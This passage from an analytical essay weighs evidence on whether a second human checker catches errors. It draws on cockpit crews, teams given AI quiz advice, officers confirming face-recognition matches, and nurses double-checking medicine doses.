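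The monitoring pilot therefore hears the answer before checking it, which seems to make the check less independent. The check can still work because the pilot compares the announcement with the cleared route, which doesn't depend on the colleague's judgement. The plane's movement then gives both pilots new evidence. But if Adams tells Baker that she intends to confirm the match, he can check her answer only against the two pictures she has already seen. To give him a check like the monitoring pilot's, the force would have to provide other evidence, such as the wanted man's height, or whether he was already in prison on the day the camera filmed the passer-by.

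Dividing the work this way means fewer tasks get two full checks. Both pilots can still make the same error if they read the same faulty display. If one pilot calls out a wrong altitude, the other won't catch the error by checking it against the instrument that produced it.

Shively and colleagues credit decades of teamwork with contributing to aviation's safety record. That contribution is hard to quantify because engines, navigation and warning systems improved over the same decades. The industry-wide record also doesn't measure what share of errors a monitoring pilot catches.

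### When the second pilot defers to the first

*Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (Fabre, 2018) describes a 1970s simulator study in which the captain faked a collapse while the plane was coming in to land. Almost a quarter of the first officers did not take control. A collapsed captain is much easier to notice than a wrong number on a screen, so these first officers probably didn't fail for lack of attention. Fabre suggests that a first officer can feel less responsible than the captain, or less entitled to act. Fabre also doubts that a new study would give such a bad result, because cockpits have changed so much since.

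The captain is legally responsible for the flight, earns more than the first officer, and is usually more experienced and often much older. Before take-off, the captain decides who will fly and who will monitor. If the captain flies, the first officer is responsible for catching the captain's mistakes.

In 2011, the first officer of First Air flight 6560 noticed that the plane was drifting off course as it approached an Arctic airport. The captain had flown in the region many times and believed that the nearby magnetic pole was disturbing the instruments. He ignored repeated warnings and suggestions to abandon the approach, and the crash killed 12 people. The first officer had caught the error, but as in Shaun Thompson's case, the doubt didn't stop the action.

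According to Fabre, the first officer on Korean Air cargo flight 8509 noticed the captain's catastrophic error and said nothing. The plane hit the ground less than a minute after take-off. Fabre attributes the silence to fear of reprisal from a domineering captain, but nobody could confirm that because everyone on board died.

If Adams were Baker's sergeant, a unanimity rule would stop her from overruling him, but it wouldn't make him less reluctant to contradict her. Suppose Baker notices that the ears don't match, decides that Adams must know better, and presses "confirm". More training in comparing faces wouldn't help, because he has already found the error.

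Like the court order about invented citations, accident reports can't show how common this is, because they leave out the flights on which a first officer spoke up and the captain corrected the mistake.

Fabre still sees value in rank. In 2009 a captain and his first officer landed a plane with no working engines on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The next year, a Qantas crew dealt with 55 failures after an engine exploded. Fabre credits a clear chain of command in both cases, and blames the lack of one for the loss of a flight from Rio to Paris, which had two first officers at the controls. But a pilot in an emergency needs one decision within seconds, while Adams and Baker usually have longer. Their rule also depends on Baker being able to refuse.

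### Groups that receive the same AI advice

Airline crews talk to each other while they work, and two officers could do the same. In recent experiments, researchers gave AI advice to whole teams, or to people who also had a second opinion. The results give some idea of whether talking helps people catch a machine's mistakes.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. For each question, a team of up to three first agreed on an answer without help. The team then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and discussed them before giving a final answer. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, which were much weaker than today's. An agent picked at random was right 59 per cent of the time.

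The teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time and their final answers 82 per cent, which was better than always picking the more accurate agent on each question. When a team had a correct answer, the AI talked it out of that answer in only 1.7 per cent of cases. In 5.5 per cent of cases, a team reached the right answer when neither it nor the AI had started with it, so the teams did more than choose between the initial answers.

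Agreement caused much more trouble. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, they misled initially correct teams more than 10 per cent of the time. When a team was wrong and one agent agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and found that strong teams were particularly prone to it.

That figure may also reflect the difficulty of the questions. A question that a team of experts and an AI both answer with the same mistake is probably harder than most, and teams might have stuck to their mistake even without the AI's support. The researchers can't separate the two explanations because they observed a tournament and did not assign the advice at random. They also had no comparison with players who saw the AI's answers alone, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from discussion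 and how much from the advice.

The confidence scores were little help. When teams changed an answer because of them, they were right only 52 per cent of the time. The scores came from different agents, and 90 per cent from one did not mean the same as 90 per cent from another. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question worked better, and made teams more willing to abandon a wrong answer. An alert that pointed out particular features of the two faces might do the same for Baker, though it might also steer both officers towards the same features.

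At the station, the software's alert and Adams's "yes" could affect Baker the way two agreeing agents affected the quiz teams. If Adams relied on the software, they are only one reason to believe in the match, though they look like two.

Second opinions can also make people follow a machine less closely. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes three randomised experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI. When they always saw a second opinion beside it, they followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. At the station, that would mean fewer wrongful stops but more wanted people walking free. Letting people choose when to ask a peer sometimes reduced their reliance on wrong advice without making them reject more right advice, but a rule that requires two people to verify every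 match doesn't allow that choice.

The timing of the advice may matter too. The quiz teams committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Natali et al. (2026) distinguish this "group-first" order from "AI-first", in which the group starts with the AI's answer. Checking an alert is always AI-first, because there is nothing to check until the software has given its answer.

The strongest evidence that shared advice need not produce shared errors comes from medicine. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught medical novices at a Chinese hospital to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. In the first of two experiments, 336 of them each judged 30 scans, some with help from an AI that was right about 25 of the 30. Among those who had trained without the AI, help with the scans raised accuracy from 68 to 76 per cent.

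The researchers then formed imaginary committees of three and took the majority verdict of each. Without the AI, committees were right 70.5 per cent of the time, 5.1 percentage points below the rate expected if members' errors were independent. With it, they were right 82.6 per cent of the time, only 2.3 points below the expected rate. Without the AI, the novices had tended to get the same difficult scans wrong. The AI helped them with many of those scans, which made their errors less alike. A shared source can therefore remove common-cause errors as well as create them.

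Novices who had trained with the AI and then worked without it were more accurate than those who had never had it, but their committees fell 6.4 points short of independence. He and his colleagues see this as a limit on what groups gain when their members learn from the same machine. Two officers who took the same course on comparing faces could have a similar problem.

The good result with the AI's help is an average over scans that the AI mostly got right. Every false match that reaches Adams and Baker at the station is a software error, so the five scans that the AI got wrong are a closer comparison. On those scans, a third of the novices who had the AI's help only while judging the scans gave the same wrong answer as the AI. Some of them might have given that answer without its help, since a scan that misleads the AI may also be hard for people.

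## How well people check a face match

The EU AI Act requires Adams and Baker to decide whether two pictures show the same stranger, a different task from answering quiz questions or reading CT scans. Psychologists have studied this task for decades and found that people make many mistakes, even with good photographs and plenty of time, and that a second opinion usually helps. But most of the evidence comes from people comparing photographs at a desk, and none of it tests the two-person rule.

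### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

Most people can recognise a friend in a blurred snapshot because they have seen that face in varied lighting and with varied expressions. With a stranger, they have only the two pictures to compare, and they can't tell whether a nose looks narrower because it belongs to someone else or because the camera lens was different. *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching* (White, Burton and colleagues, 2013) points out that two photographs of one person can differ more than photographs of two people.

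According to *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (2026), average accuracy in laboratory tests often falls between 60 and 90 per cent. Training courses lasting hours or days either raise it by about 6 per cent or have no effect.

Checking faces for a living doesn't seem to help much either. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else. They did no better than students on other tests, and officers with long service did no better than new recruits. Some officers were very accurate, though, so a police force could learn more about Adams and Baker from a face-matching test than from their length of service.

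### Lookalikes chosen from a million passports

These tests used either mismatched pairs that people had put together or ordinary impostors. A false match at the station is likely to be a closer lookalike, because it comes from a search for the most similar face.

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), passport staff checked the results of a face recognition search. Each person saw an applicant's photograph above eight others and had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say there was no match. Commercial software had chosen the eight from over a million passports. In half of the lists, the researchers had replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant.

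Students and members of the public were right 47.6 per cent of the time, and passport officers who checked such lists as part of their daily work were right 48.1 per cent of the time. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent but never caught a fraud. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, were right 69.1 per cent of the time. They overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else but picked the wrong person less often, which is the skill Adams and Baker need most.

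Ageing was part of the difficulty, since the two photographs of an adult applicant were nearly ten years apart on average. But it can't explain the mistakes people made when the applicant wasn't in the list at all. White and colleagues attribute those mistakes to the software's ability to find close lookalikes in a huge database. In a comparison they made afterwards, people were slightly more accurate with non-white applicants than with white ones, 52 against 48 per cent. This fits their explanation, because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders were white, so the software had more faces to choose from when searching for lookalikes of white applicants.

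People who are naturally good at recognising faces, known as super-recognisers, also do better with these lists. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven of them scored 76 per cent, while students scored 46 per cent. The super-recognisers' scores did not differ significantly from the examiners', but seven people in each group are too few to rank the two groups.

### Stricter software leaves harder mistakes

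The passport software dates from around 2013. In a benchmark test at the time, it put the right person among its top eight results in about 90 per cent of searches. With good photographs like the ones governments collect, current systems can miss fewer than 1 per cent of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*).

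Edakoth and colleagues tested whether people can catch the mistakes that face-matching software still makes. They ran four commercial algorithms on photographs of about 2,100 people, making about nine million comparisons in all, and selected the pairs of different people that each algorithm rated most similar. They then showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person. The volunteers had no time limit and did not know the software's results.

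The table groups the false matches by how rarely the software would make such a mistake.

| The software confuses | False matches that volunteers accepted |
|---|---|
| between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs | 8.5% |
| between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million pairs | 21% |

Under strict settings, the share of false matches that volunteers detected fell from 91.5 to 79 per cent, so the share they missed more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues, who warn that strict settings make human oversight harder, write incorrectly that detection rates "dropped by more than half". Strict settings are still much safer overall, because they produce about a hundred times fewer false matches. Each one is about two and a half times as likely to get past a volunteer, so about forty times fewer get through.

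A miss rate of 21 per cent is probably too optimistic for the two officers, Adams and Baker. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the station software makes about one mistake in 100 million comparisons, a stricter setting than any in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do worse on matches made at stricter settings, and expect images in real use to be poorer than the ones they tested. The 30 per cent miss rate used for the officers so far is therefore not pessimistic.

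The volunteers also recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches. If two of them had to agree on each match, and their mistakes were independent, they would confirm 45 per cent. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the researchers had chosen the true matches that the software scored as least alike, and three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers suspicious. It still suggests that requiring untrained checkers to agree could let many wanted people go.

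The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but volunteers caught the mistakes of some more often than others. Among the strictest matches, the published scores imply that volunteers accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 per cent from another and 29 per cent from the last. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should take this into account. But each percentage comes from only three pairs of faces. About 200 volunteers judged each set, so the experiment shows convincingly that some pairs were harder than others, but another three pairs from the same algorithm could have changed the ranking.

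### Experts against the software of 2017

Professional examiners normally take days or weeks over a comparison. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave examiners three months to compare 20 very difficult face pairs using their usual tools. Other groups and four algorithms judged the same pairs.

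The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a person gives a higher "same person" rating to a true match than to a false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| | Typical (median) score |
|---|---|
| 57 forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| 30 face reviewers, trained for quicker checks | 0.87 |
| 13 super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| 53 fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| 31 students | 0.68 |
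| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

In two years the software went from performing about as well as a student to performing slightly better than a typical examiner, and it has improved much more since. A police force that buys current software should assume it compares good photographs better than most of its officers do.

Examiners rarely made confident mistakes, giving the strongest "same person" rating to only 0.9 per cent of the false matches, or about four judgements out of 456. But each group of specialists had at least one member who scored below the typical student. Job title is a better guide to accuracy than length of service, but it doesn't replace testing each person.

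The students worked through the pairs in a single session, so part of the gap between them and the examiners may come from differences in time and tools. An officer using a handheld device on a station platform works in conditions closer to the students' than to the examiners'.

### How far a verdict moves people

Adams and Baker know that the software has found a match before they look at the pictures. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such knowledge affects people's judgements. They analysed the answers of 343 volunteers, who rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label giving an earlier verdict, which they believed came from a computer or a person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and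 "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the right answer.

The labels shifted the ratings by a full step, for example from unsure to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched. The volunteers had said they trusted computers more than people to identify someone, but both kinds of label shifted their ratings equally. Adams's "yes" could therefore sway Baker as much as the software's alert does, although nobody in this experiment saw both.

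The labels did not make people worse at telling true matches from false ones. If the volunteers had looked less carefully because someone had already answered, their ratings should have separated the two less clearly. Howard and colleagues conclude that people paid as much attention as before but needed less resemblance to say "same". The same kind of failure misled Adams and Baker over the two brothers, and asking them to concentrate would not have prevented it. But each volunteer rated only a dozen pairs, in about 15 minutes. An officer who has confirmed hundreds of true alerts might also lose attention.

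Telling people to ignore the verdict may not be enough. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, warned 30 students that some labels were wrong and that they should disregard them. Of the 210 pairs each student saw, 60 per cent had a correct label, 20 per cent had a wrong one and 20 per cent were labelled "unresolved".

| | Correct label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
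|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 81% right | 76% right | 72% right |
| Different people | 69% right | 63% right | 61% right |

The labels had some effect, since students were more accurate with correct labels than with wrong ones. But a false match at the station corresponds to the bottom right cell, where two different people are labelled "same". Students judged those pairs correctly 61 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for different people shown without a label. The difference is tiny, and each student judged only three pairs of each kind, so chance could have hidden a larger effect or produced this one. Even without a label, students missed more than a third of the impostors, which is a bigger problem than any effect of the label.

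The software's answer seems to influence people more when the faces are hard to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that it swayed people more when masks covered part of the faces. A shadow across the jaw hides some of the same features. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports a similar effect when people are rushed, and officers have little time to check a match when a man is walking towards a train.

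### Falling short of the machine

In experiments by Carragher and Hancock, reviewed in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people who saw the verdicts of a highly accurate system also matched faces better than they had without it. But they did worse than the system alone, because they overruled many of its correct answers and let some of its mistakes stand. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave people the output of a real system that made no errors on their test, and no participant did as well.

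A human check can still be worth keeping at the station even if the officer makes mistakes. The software alone would act on every alert, including every false match, so a checker who catches even half of the false matches prevents some wrongful stops. An officer who also rejects some true matches may make the system less accurate overall and still be worth having, if a wrongful stop does much more harm than a missed suspect.

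Accuracy also depends on who does the checking. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), the people who did best with the software's help tended to be those who were already good without it. Participants also trusted automation more after using the software. If the same happens to officers, Adams may be most sceptical of it in her first week.

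### What a second opinion adds

The simplest way to combine two people's judgments is to average their ratings without letting them meet. Averaging helps because people are inconsistent. If Adams rates a pair of faces slightly too high and Baker rates it slightly too low, the two errors partly cancel.

The table uses the same 0.5-to-1 score as before. The first two rows come from White and colleagues' 2013 experiments. The third comes from *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the answers that examiners, students and the other groups had given to the 20 difficult pairs.

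| | One person | Two people, averaged | Two people if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, rating similarity | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Harder test, rating "same person" | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| The 20 difficult pairs, random partners | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The last column assumes that both people are equally good and that their errors are independent. Under the usual statistical model of such ratings, averaging the two people's ratings then makes true and false matches about 1.4 times as distinct. The estimate is rough because real partners differ in ability. Even so, pairs got most of the benefit that independence would give, much more than Skitka's flight crews did. But nobody in these tests had seen a machine's verdict, so only the faces themselves were pushing both partners towards the same wrong answer.

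People did make some of the same errors, and this became clear in larger groups. In one of White's experiments, scores stopped improving after about ten people because most viewers found some pairs of different people more alike than some pairs of the same person. Averaging removes each person's random errors but not the shared ones. Scores also depended on the question. Groups of 29 scored 0.92 when each person rated how similar the faces were, but 0.985 when they rated how likely the pictures were to show the same person. A form that asks Baker whether the man "resembles" the suspect would therefore be a poor choice.

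Some of the gain may be possible without Baker. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that combining several decisions by the same person also improves accuracy, since people don't always give the same answer to the same pair. A fair trial of the two-person rule would compare one check each by Adams and Baker with two checks by Adams, which take about as much time. Baker's advantage is that he may notice things Adams overlooks every time.

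Averaging works best when partners are about equally good. In the 2025 study, Phillips and colleagues combined every possible pair among 73 people and found that the gain over the better partner shrank as the gap in ability grew. With a weak partner, a pair could score lower than the stronger person did alone. The researchers then chose the best set of partners for the 20 difficult face pairs, and the average score rose to 0.96, against 0.87 for random partners. The 0.96 overstates what a police force could achieve, because the researchers chose and scored the partners using the same answers, whereas a force would have to choose its pairs before seeing how they did on new faces.

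Small groups of specialists can be extremely accurate. In their 2018 study, Phillips and colleagues found that the typical group of three super-recognisers or four examiners made no errors. One examiner's rating averaged with the best algorithm's score did better than two examiners, presumably because people and software make different mistakes. But at the station, the software has already called the two faces a match, so averaging its score with Adams's rating would pull every false match towards "yes". A different algorithm might help, because algorithms may be fooled by different faces. Only three of the 33 false matches that Edakoth and colleagues used came from more than one algorithm. This is weak evidence, since an algorithm could have wrongly accepted a pair without ranking it near the top.

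These gains depend on ratings, whereas Adams and Baker answer yes or no. When White and colleagues pooled yes-or-no answers from 300 people, they counted a split pair as "same", and pairs did worse than individuals. The unanimity rule counts a split as "no", so this result isn't evidence against two-person verification. White and colleagues also report that pairs did worse on true matches, which must be a mistake, because counting a pair as "same" when only one person says so can't lower the number of true matches accepted.

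### Does talking help?

Officers who disagree about a face will want to discuss it. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had students compare faces alone, then with a partner at one screen, then alone again. The partners discussed each pair of faces and gave a joint answer. They were consistently more accurate than people working alone.

A pair could do better than the average person just by following its better member, so Dowsett and Burton also compared each pair with the partner who had scored higher alone. On a fairly easy test, the pairs got 93.9 per cent right and the better partners 90.6, a difference that could be due to chance. On a harder test, the pairs got 86.7 per cent right and the better partners 80.6, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The pairs' true advantage may be slightly larger. The partner who scores higher on a short test has often been a little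 lucky, so 80.6 per cent probably overstates the better partners' ability.

The gain from working in pairs doesn't seem to come from people trying harder in company, since those who gave their answers aloud to an experimenter did no better than those alone in the room. There is also no sign that loafing cancelled the gain, but the sessions were short and each partner could see whether the other was looking at the screen.

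Dowsett and Burton attribute the benefit of working in pairs to the exchange of information, but they did not compare discussion with simply combining two people's separate answers. From research that made this comparison, Phillips and colleagues conclude that discussing answers and averaging them bring similar gains. If so, most of the benefit comes from having two opinions, and officers could record theirs before they speak without losing much accuracy. Discussion may still help people learn. In Dowsett and Burton's experiments, the weaker partners did better on their own afterwards, while people who had practised only alone did not improve. Some of that improvement could be regression to the mean, because the researchers identified the weaker partners by their low first scores.

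### Two wrongful arrests in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Kashmir Hill described the case that June in "Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm", an article in *The New York Times*. An examiner with the state police had searched a database with a still from the shop's security video, and the software had returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. The examiner's report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six, and a security contractor who worked for the shop picked Williams from it.

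At least three people had handled the match by then: the examiner, a detective and the contractor. The contractor could only repeat the comparison that the software had already made, because she had not been in the shop during the theft and had watched the same video from which the examiner took the still. Her choice looks like a separate check because she worked for a different organisation and had to choose among six faces instead of approving one.

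The line-up also made the mistake more likely. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and nothing suggests that it had chosen the other five that way, so a careful, honest viewer would probably have picked him. Hiding the software's result from her would have made little difference, because that result had put his photograph in the line-up. The police could have learned more by asking Williams where he had been. On the evening of the theft he was driving home from work, and he had posted a video from his car.

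A witness who saw the culprit in person can make the same mistake. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. Hill reported in the same newspaper that August that a face search using video from a petrol station had led to an old police photograph of Woodruff, which the victim picked out of a line-up. His memory was evidence that the software had not used, but it was still evidence of what the robber looked like, so a close lookalike found by the search would match it too.

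These two cases show how several people can approve a face match without adding any fact that would distinguish the suspect from a lookalike. Like court orders and accident reports, they can't show how often such checks fail.

### What officers rejected on London's streets

Fussey and Murray (2019), of the University of Essex, observed six deployments in the Metropolitan Police's first trials of live facial recognition. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* covers 42 matches. Officers judged 16 of them not credible. They tried to stop the people in the other 26 but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

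Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 rejected matches. If the officers were right about all of them, they caught 16 of 30 known false matches, or 53 per cent. If any of the 16 were true matches, or any of the four people lost in the crowd were the wrong person, the officers caught a smaller share. Even on the favourable assumption, there are so few cases that the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36 to 70 per cent. This whole range is below the 79 per cent that untrained volunteers caught among the hardest pairs in Edakoth's experiment. The volunteers had sharp, posed photographs and no time limit, and were not alerted that software had found a match.

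The software in those trials is now long out of date, and far fewer alerts are false today. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts out of 2,077 in 2024–25. This lower rate doesn't measure whether officers have become better at spotting false alerts, and the newer mistakes are probably closer lookalikes.

No published study appears to have tested two people separately checking a live biometric match. Dowsett and Burton's pairs talked to each other and saw no software verdict. White's raters worked separately but also saw no verdict. Howard's volunteers saw a verdict but had no partner. The London trials used real alerts but did not compare decisions made by one officer with those made by two.

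Ordinary police records would take a long time to provide the missing data, because so few alerts are false. A force that wanted an answer within months would have to plant false matches or give officers a large set of old alerts with known outcomes.

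## What hospitals learned from double-checking medicines

Hospitals have much more data on second checks than police forces do, because nurses have checked medicines in pairs for decades and their errors are frequent enough to study. Studies on hospital wards have found little sign that the second nurse prevents errors. But nurses on those wards almost never check independently, and when a randomised trial had nurses check independently, pairs caught more errors than nurses working alone.

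### How two nurses check one dose

Before a nurse gives certain medicines, a second nurse also checks that the patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth or into a vein, for example) and time are right. According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), the practice dates from the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors. Westbrook, a professor at Macquarie University in Sydney, campaigns to end compulsory double-checks and has led or co-written much of the later research.

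In England, each hospital trust writes its own rules on double-checking. Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, read the policies of 82 trusts. All of them required double-checks for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78 per cent required them for every medicine given to a child. With controlled drugs, the second nurse is also there to prevent theft, which only requires a witness, so a hospital might keep that check even if it caught no errors.

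Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a 16-kilogram child, so the dose is 80 milligrams. The vial contains 40 milligrams per millilitre, so the nurse should draw up 2 millilitres. But she multiplies the weight by 10 instead of 5, gets 160 milligrams, and draws up 4 millilitres.

A nurse holds out a syringe and a vial to a colleague and says, "That's 160 milligrams, so 4 millilitres. Can you check it?" He reads 40 milligrams per millilitre on the label, divides 160 by 40, and confirms that the syringe holds 4 millilitres. This is a primed double-check, because she has told him what to expect. His arithmetic is correct, but he misses her mistake because she made it in arriving at the 160 milligram dose, and he didn't repeat that step.

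In an independent double-check, the first nurse tells the second none of her figures. He reads the prescription, the child's weight and the label, works out a dose of 2 millilitres, and only then looks at the syringe. The amount in the syringe differs from his answer, so one of the nurses must have made a mistake.

Even when the nurses work separately, their errors may not be statistically independent. If someone had weighed the child in pounds and written "35" on the chart without a unit, both nurses could read it as kilograms. Both would then calculate 175 milligrams, more than twice the right dose.

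About 63 per cent of the English policies require the check to be independent, but only 26 per cent explain how to do it or why independence matters. Halligan and colleagues also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, and 4 per cent said practice always followed the policy. One officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

### Thirteen studies and two readings

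*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviews 13 studies found by searching five databases. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checks, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 examined whether double-checks reduce harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that two nurses make fewer errors than one.

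The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that recommends independent double-checks for a few dangerous medicines, disagreed. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* counts both of the good studies that measured effectiveness as favourable. One was an observational study that found lower odds of an error with a double-check. The other was a simulation, which seems to be the one the reviewers counted as showing no association.

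In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient, with some pairs using double-checks and others single checks. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Double-checking pairs caught the wrong vial every time, while single-checking pairs caught it 54 per cent of the time. For the wrong dose, the figures were 33 and 9 per cent. With so few pairs, the difference for the dose could be due to chance (*p* is about 0.07), but the difference for the vial is almost certainly real.

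The double-checking pairs caught more errors than two nurses working independently would be expected to catch. If one nurse catches 9 per cent of dosing errors, two independent nurses should catch about 17 per cent. For the vial error, they should catch about 79 per cent. The difference may be due to chance, or the instruction to double-check may have made both nurses more thorough. Even so, two pairs in three missed the wrong dose. Sometimes an inexperienced nurse correctly suspected an error and a more experienced partner talked her out of it, so a second checker can also cause an error to be missed.

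An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks. At those rates, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 medicines to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered to patients.

### Five thousand doses in a Sydney hospital

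In 2016, Westbrook's team sent observers to nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney. The observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' records with the children's charts.

Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and set out the procedure in a flow chart. Nurses double-checked over 93 per cent of these doses, but only 36 of the checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. A hint about a single step was enough for a whole check to be classed as primed rather than independent, so some of the other 3,296 checks may have been largely independent.

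| | Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | Errors per 100 doses without one | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double-check optional | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The rates are all more than 100 times higher than in the older comparison, partly because an error here meant any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing.

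The odds ratio divides the odds of an error with a double-check by the odds without one, after adjusting for 13 differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances. A ratio of 1 would mean the double-check made no difference. For the required checks, the ratio of 0.89 could easily be due to chance, and the interval runs from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. The interval is wide partly because nurses rarely skipped the check. Only 231 doses had no complete double-check, and for some of those the nurses had left out just one step.

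The study rules out a very large benefit from double-checks as nurses actually do them, such as halving the odds of an error, but the interval is compatible with a smaller, useful benefit. Westbrook's later statement that large studies had "confirmed the absence of any safety benefit" from these checks therefore goes too far. The study can't show whether independent checks work, because it included only 36 of them, too few to analyse.

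The time double-checking takes is much clearer than its benefit. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time it took to find her. In a hospital that gives about 1,800 doses a day, this came to about 133 hours of nursing a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts.

### Why optional checks went with fewer errors

For the other 1,577 doses, mostly lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, the nurses could decide for themselves whether to double-check. They double-checked 416, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. This is surprising because only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so if priming makes a check useless, nearly all of them should have been useless.

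One explanation is that nurses chose to double-check when conditions were already good. They double-checked more often after six in the evening and when they weren't multitasking. A nurse with time to fetch a colleague also has time to measure a dose carefully, so she might make fewer errors even if the colleague did nothing. The researchers adjusted for multitasking but had no measure of how careful each nurse was.

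Nurses may also have asked for help when they were unsure, and those with under two years' experience chose double-checks more often. If so, the double-checked doses were the harder ones, and the comparison would understate the benefit. There were 17 dose errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 29 without, as one would expect if nurses were asking colleagues to help with sums. A colleague who knows there is a doubt also has more reason to look properly than a nurse on her tenth compulsory check of the shift.

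But required and optional checks may have the same modest benefit. Only the optional checks had a statistically significant result, but the two results don't differ significantly from each other. Their confidence intervals overlap a great deal, and a direct comparison of the odds ratios gives a *p*-value of about 0.3.

### A trial that made nurses check independently

In March 2026, Westbrook's team published a randomised trial that tested what the Sydney study could not. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, two per simulation. Each nurse did both single checks and independent double-checks, in random order. The researchers planted errors in the sets of medicines, giving the nurses 640 chances to catch an error across 1,160 doses.

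The first two columns of the table show the share of errors that the nurses caught. The last column shows the share that two nurses would catch if each did as well as a nurse working alone and their misses were statistically independent.

| | One nurse | Independent double-check | Prediction for two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
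| More experienced | 63% | 83% | 86% |

Overall, the double-check cut the share of missed errors from 34 to 22 per cent. This is a worthwhile reduction, but only about half of what we would expect if the two checkers missed errors independently.

Social loafing and a tendency to miss the same errors both seem to have weakened the second check. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors when they worked in pairs. The pair's combined result was better than one nurse's, so this figure must describe the individual nurse who checked first. If both nurses slackened by that much, each would catch about 60 per cent of the errors, and together they would catch about 84 per cent if their misses were independent. Loafing would then explain about five of the 11 missing percentage points, and errors that both nurses tended to miss would explain the other six. This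 division is rough, since the second nurse may have slackened more or less than the first, but it suggests that making the nurses work separately didn't solve either problem.

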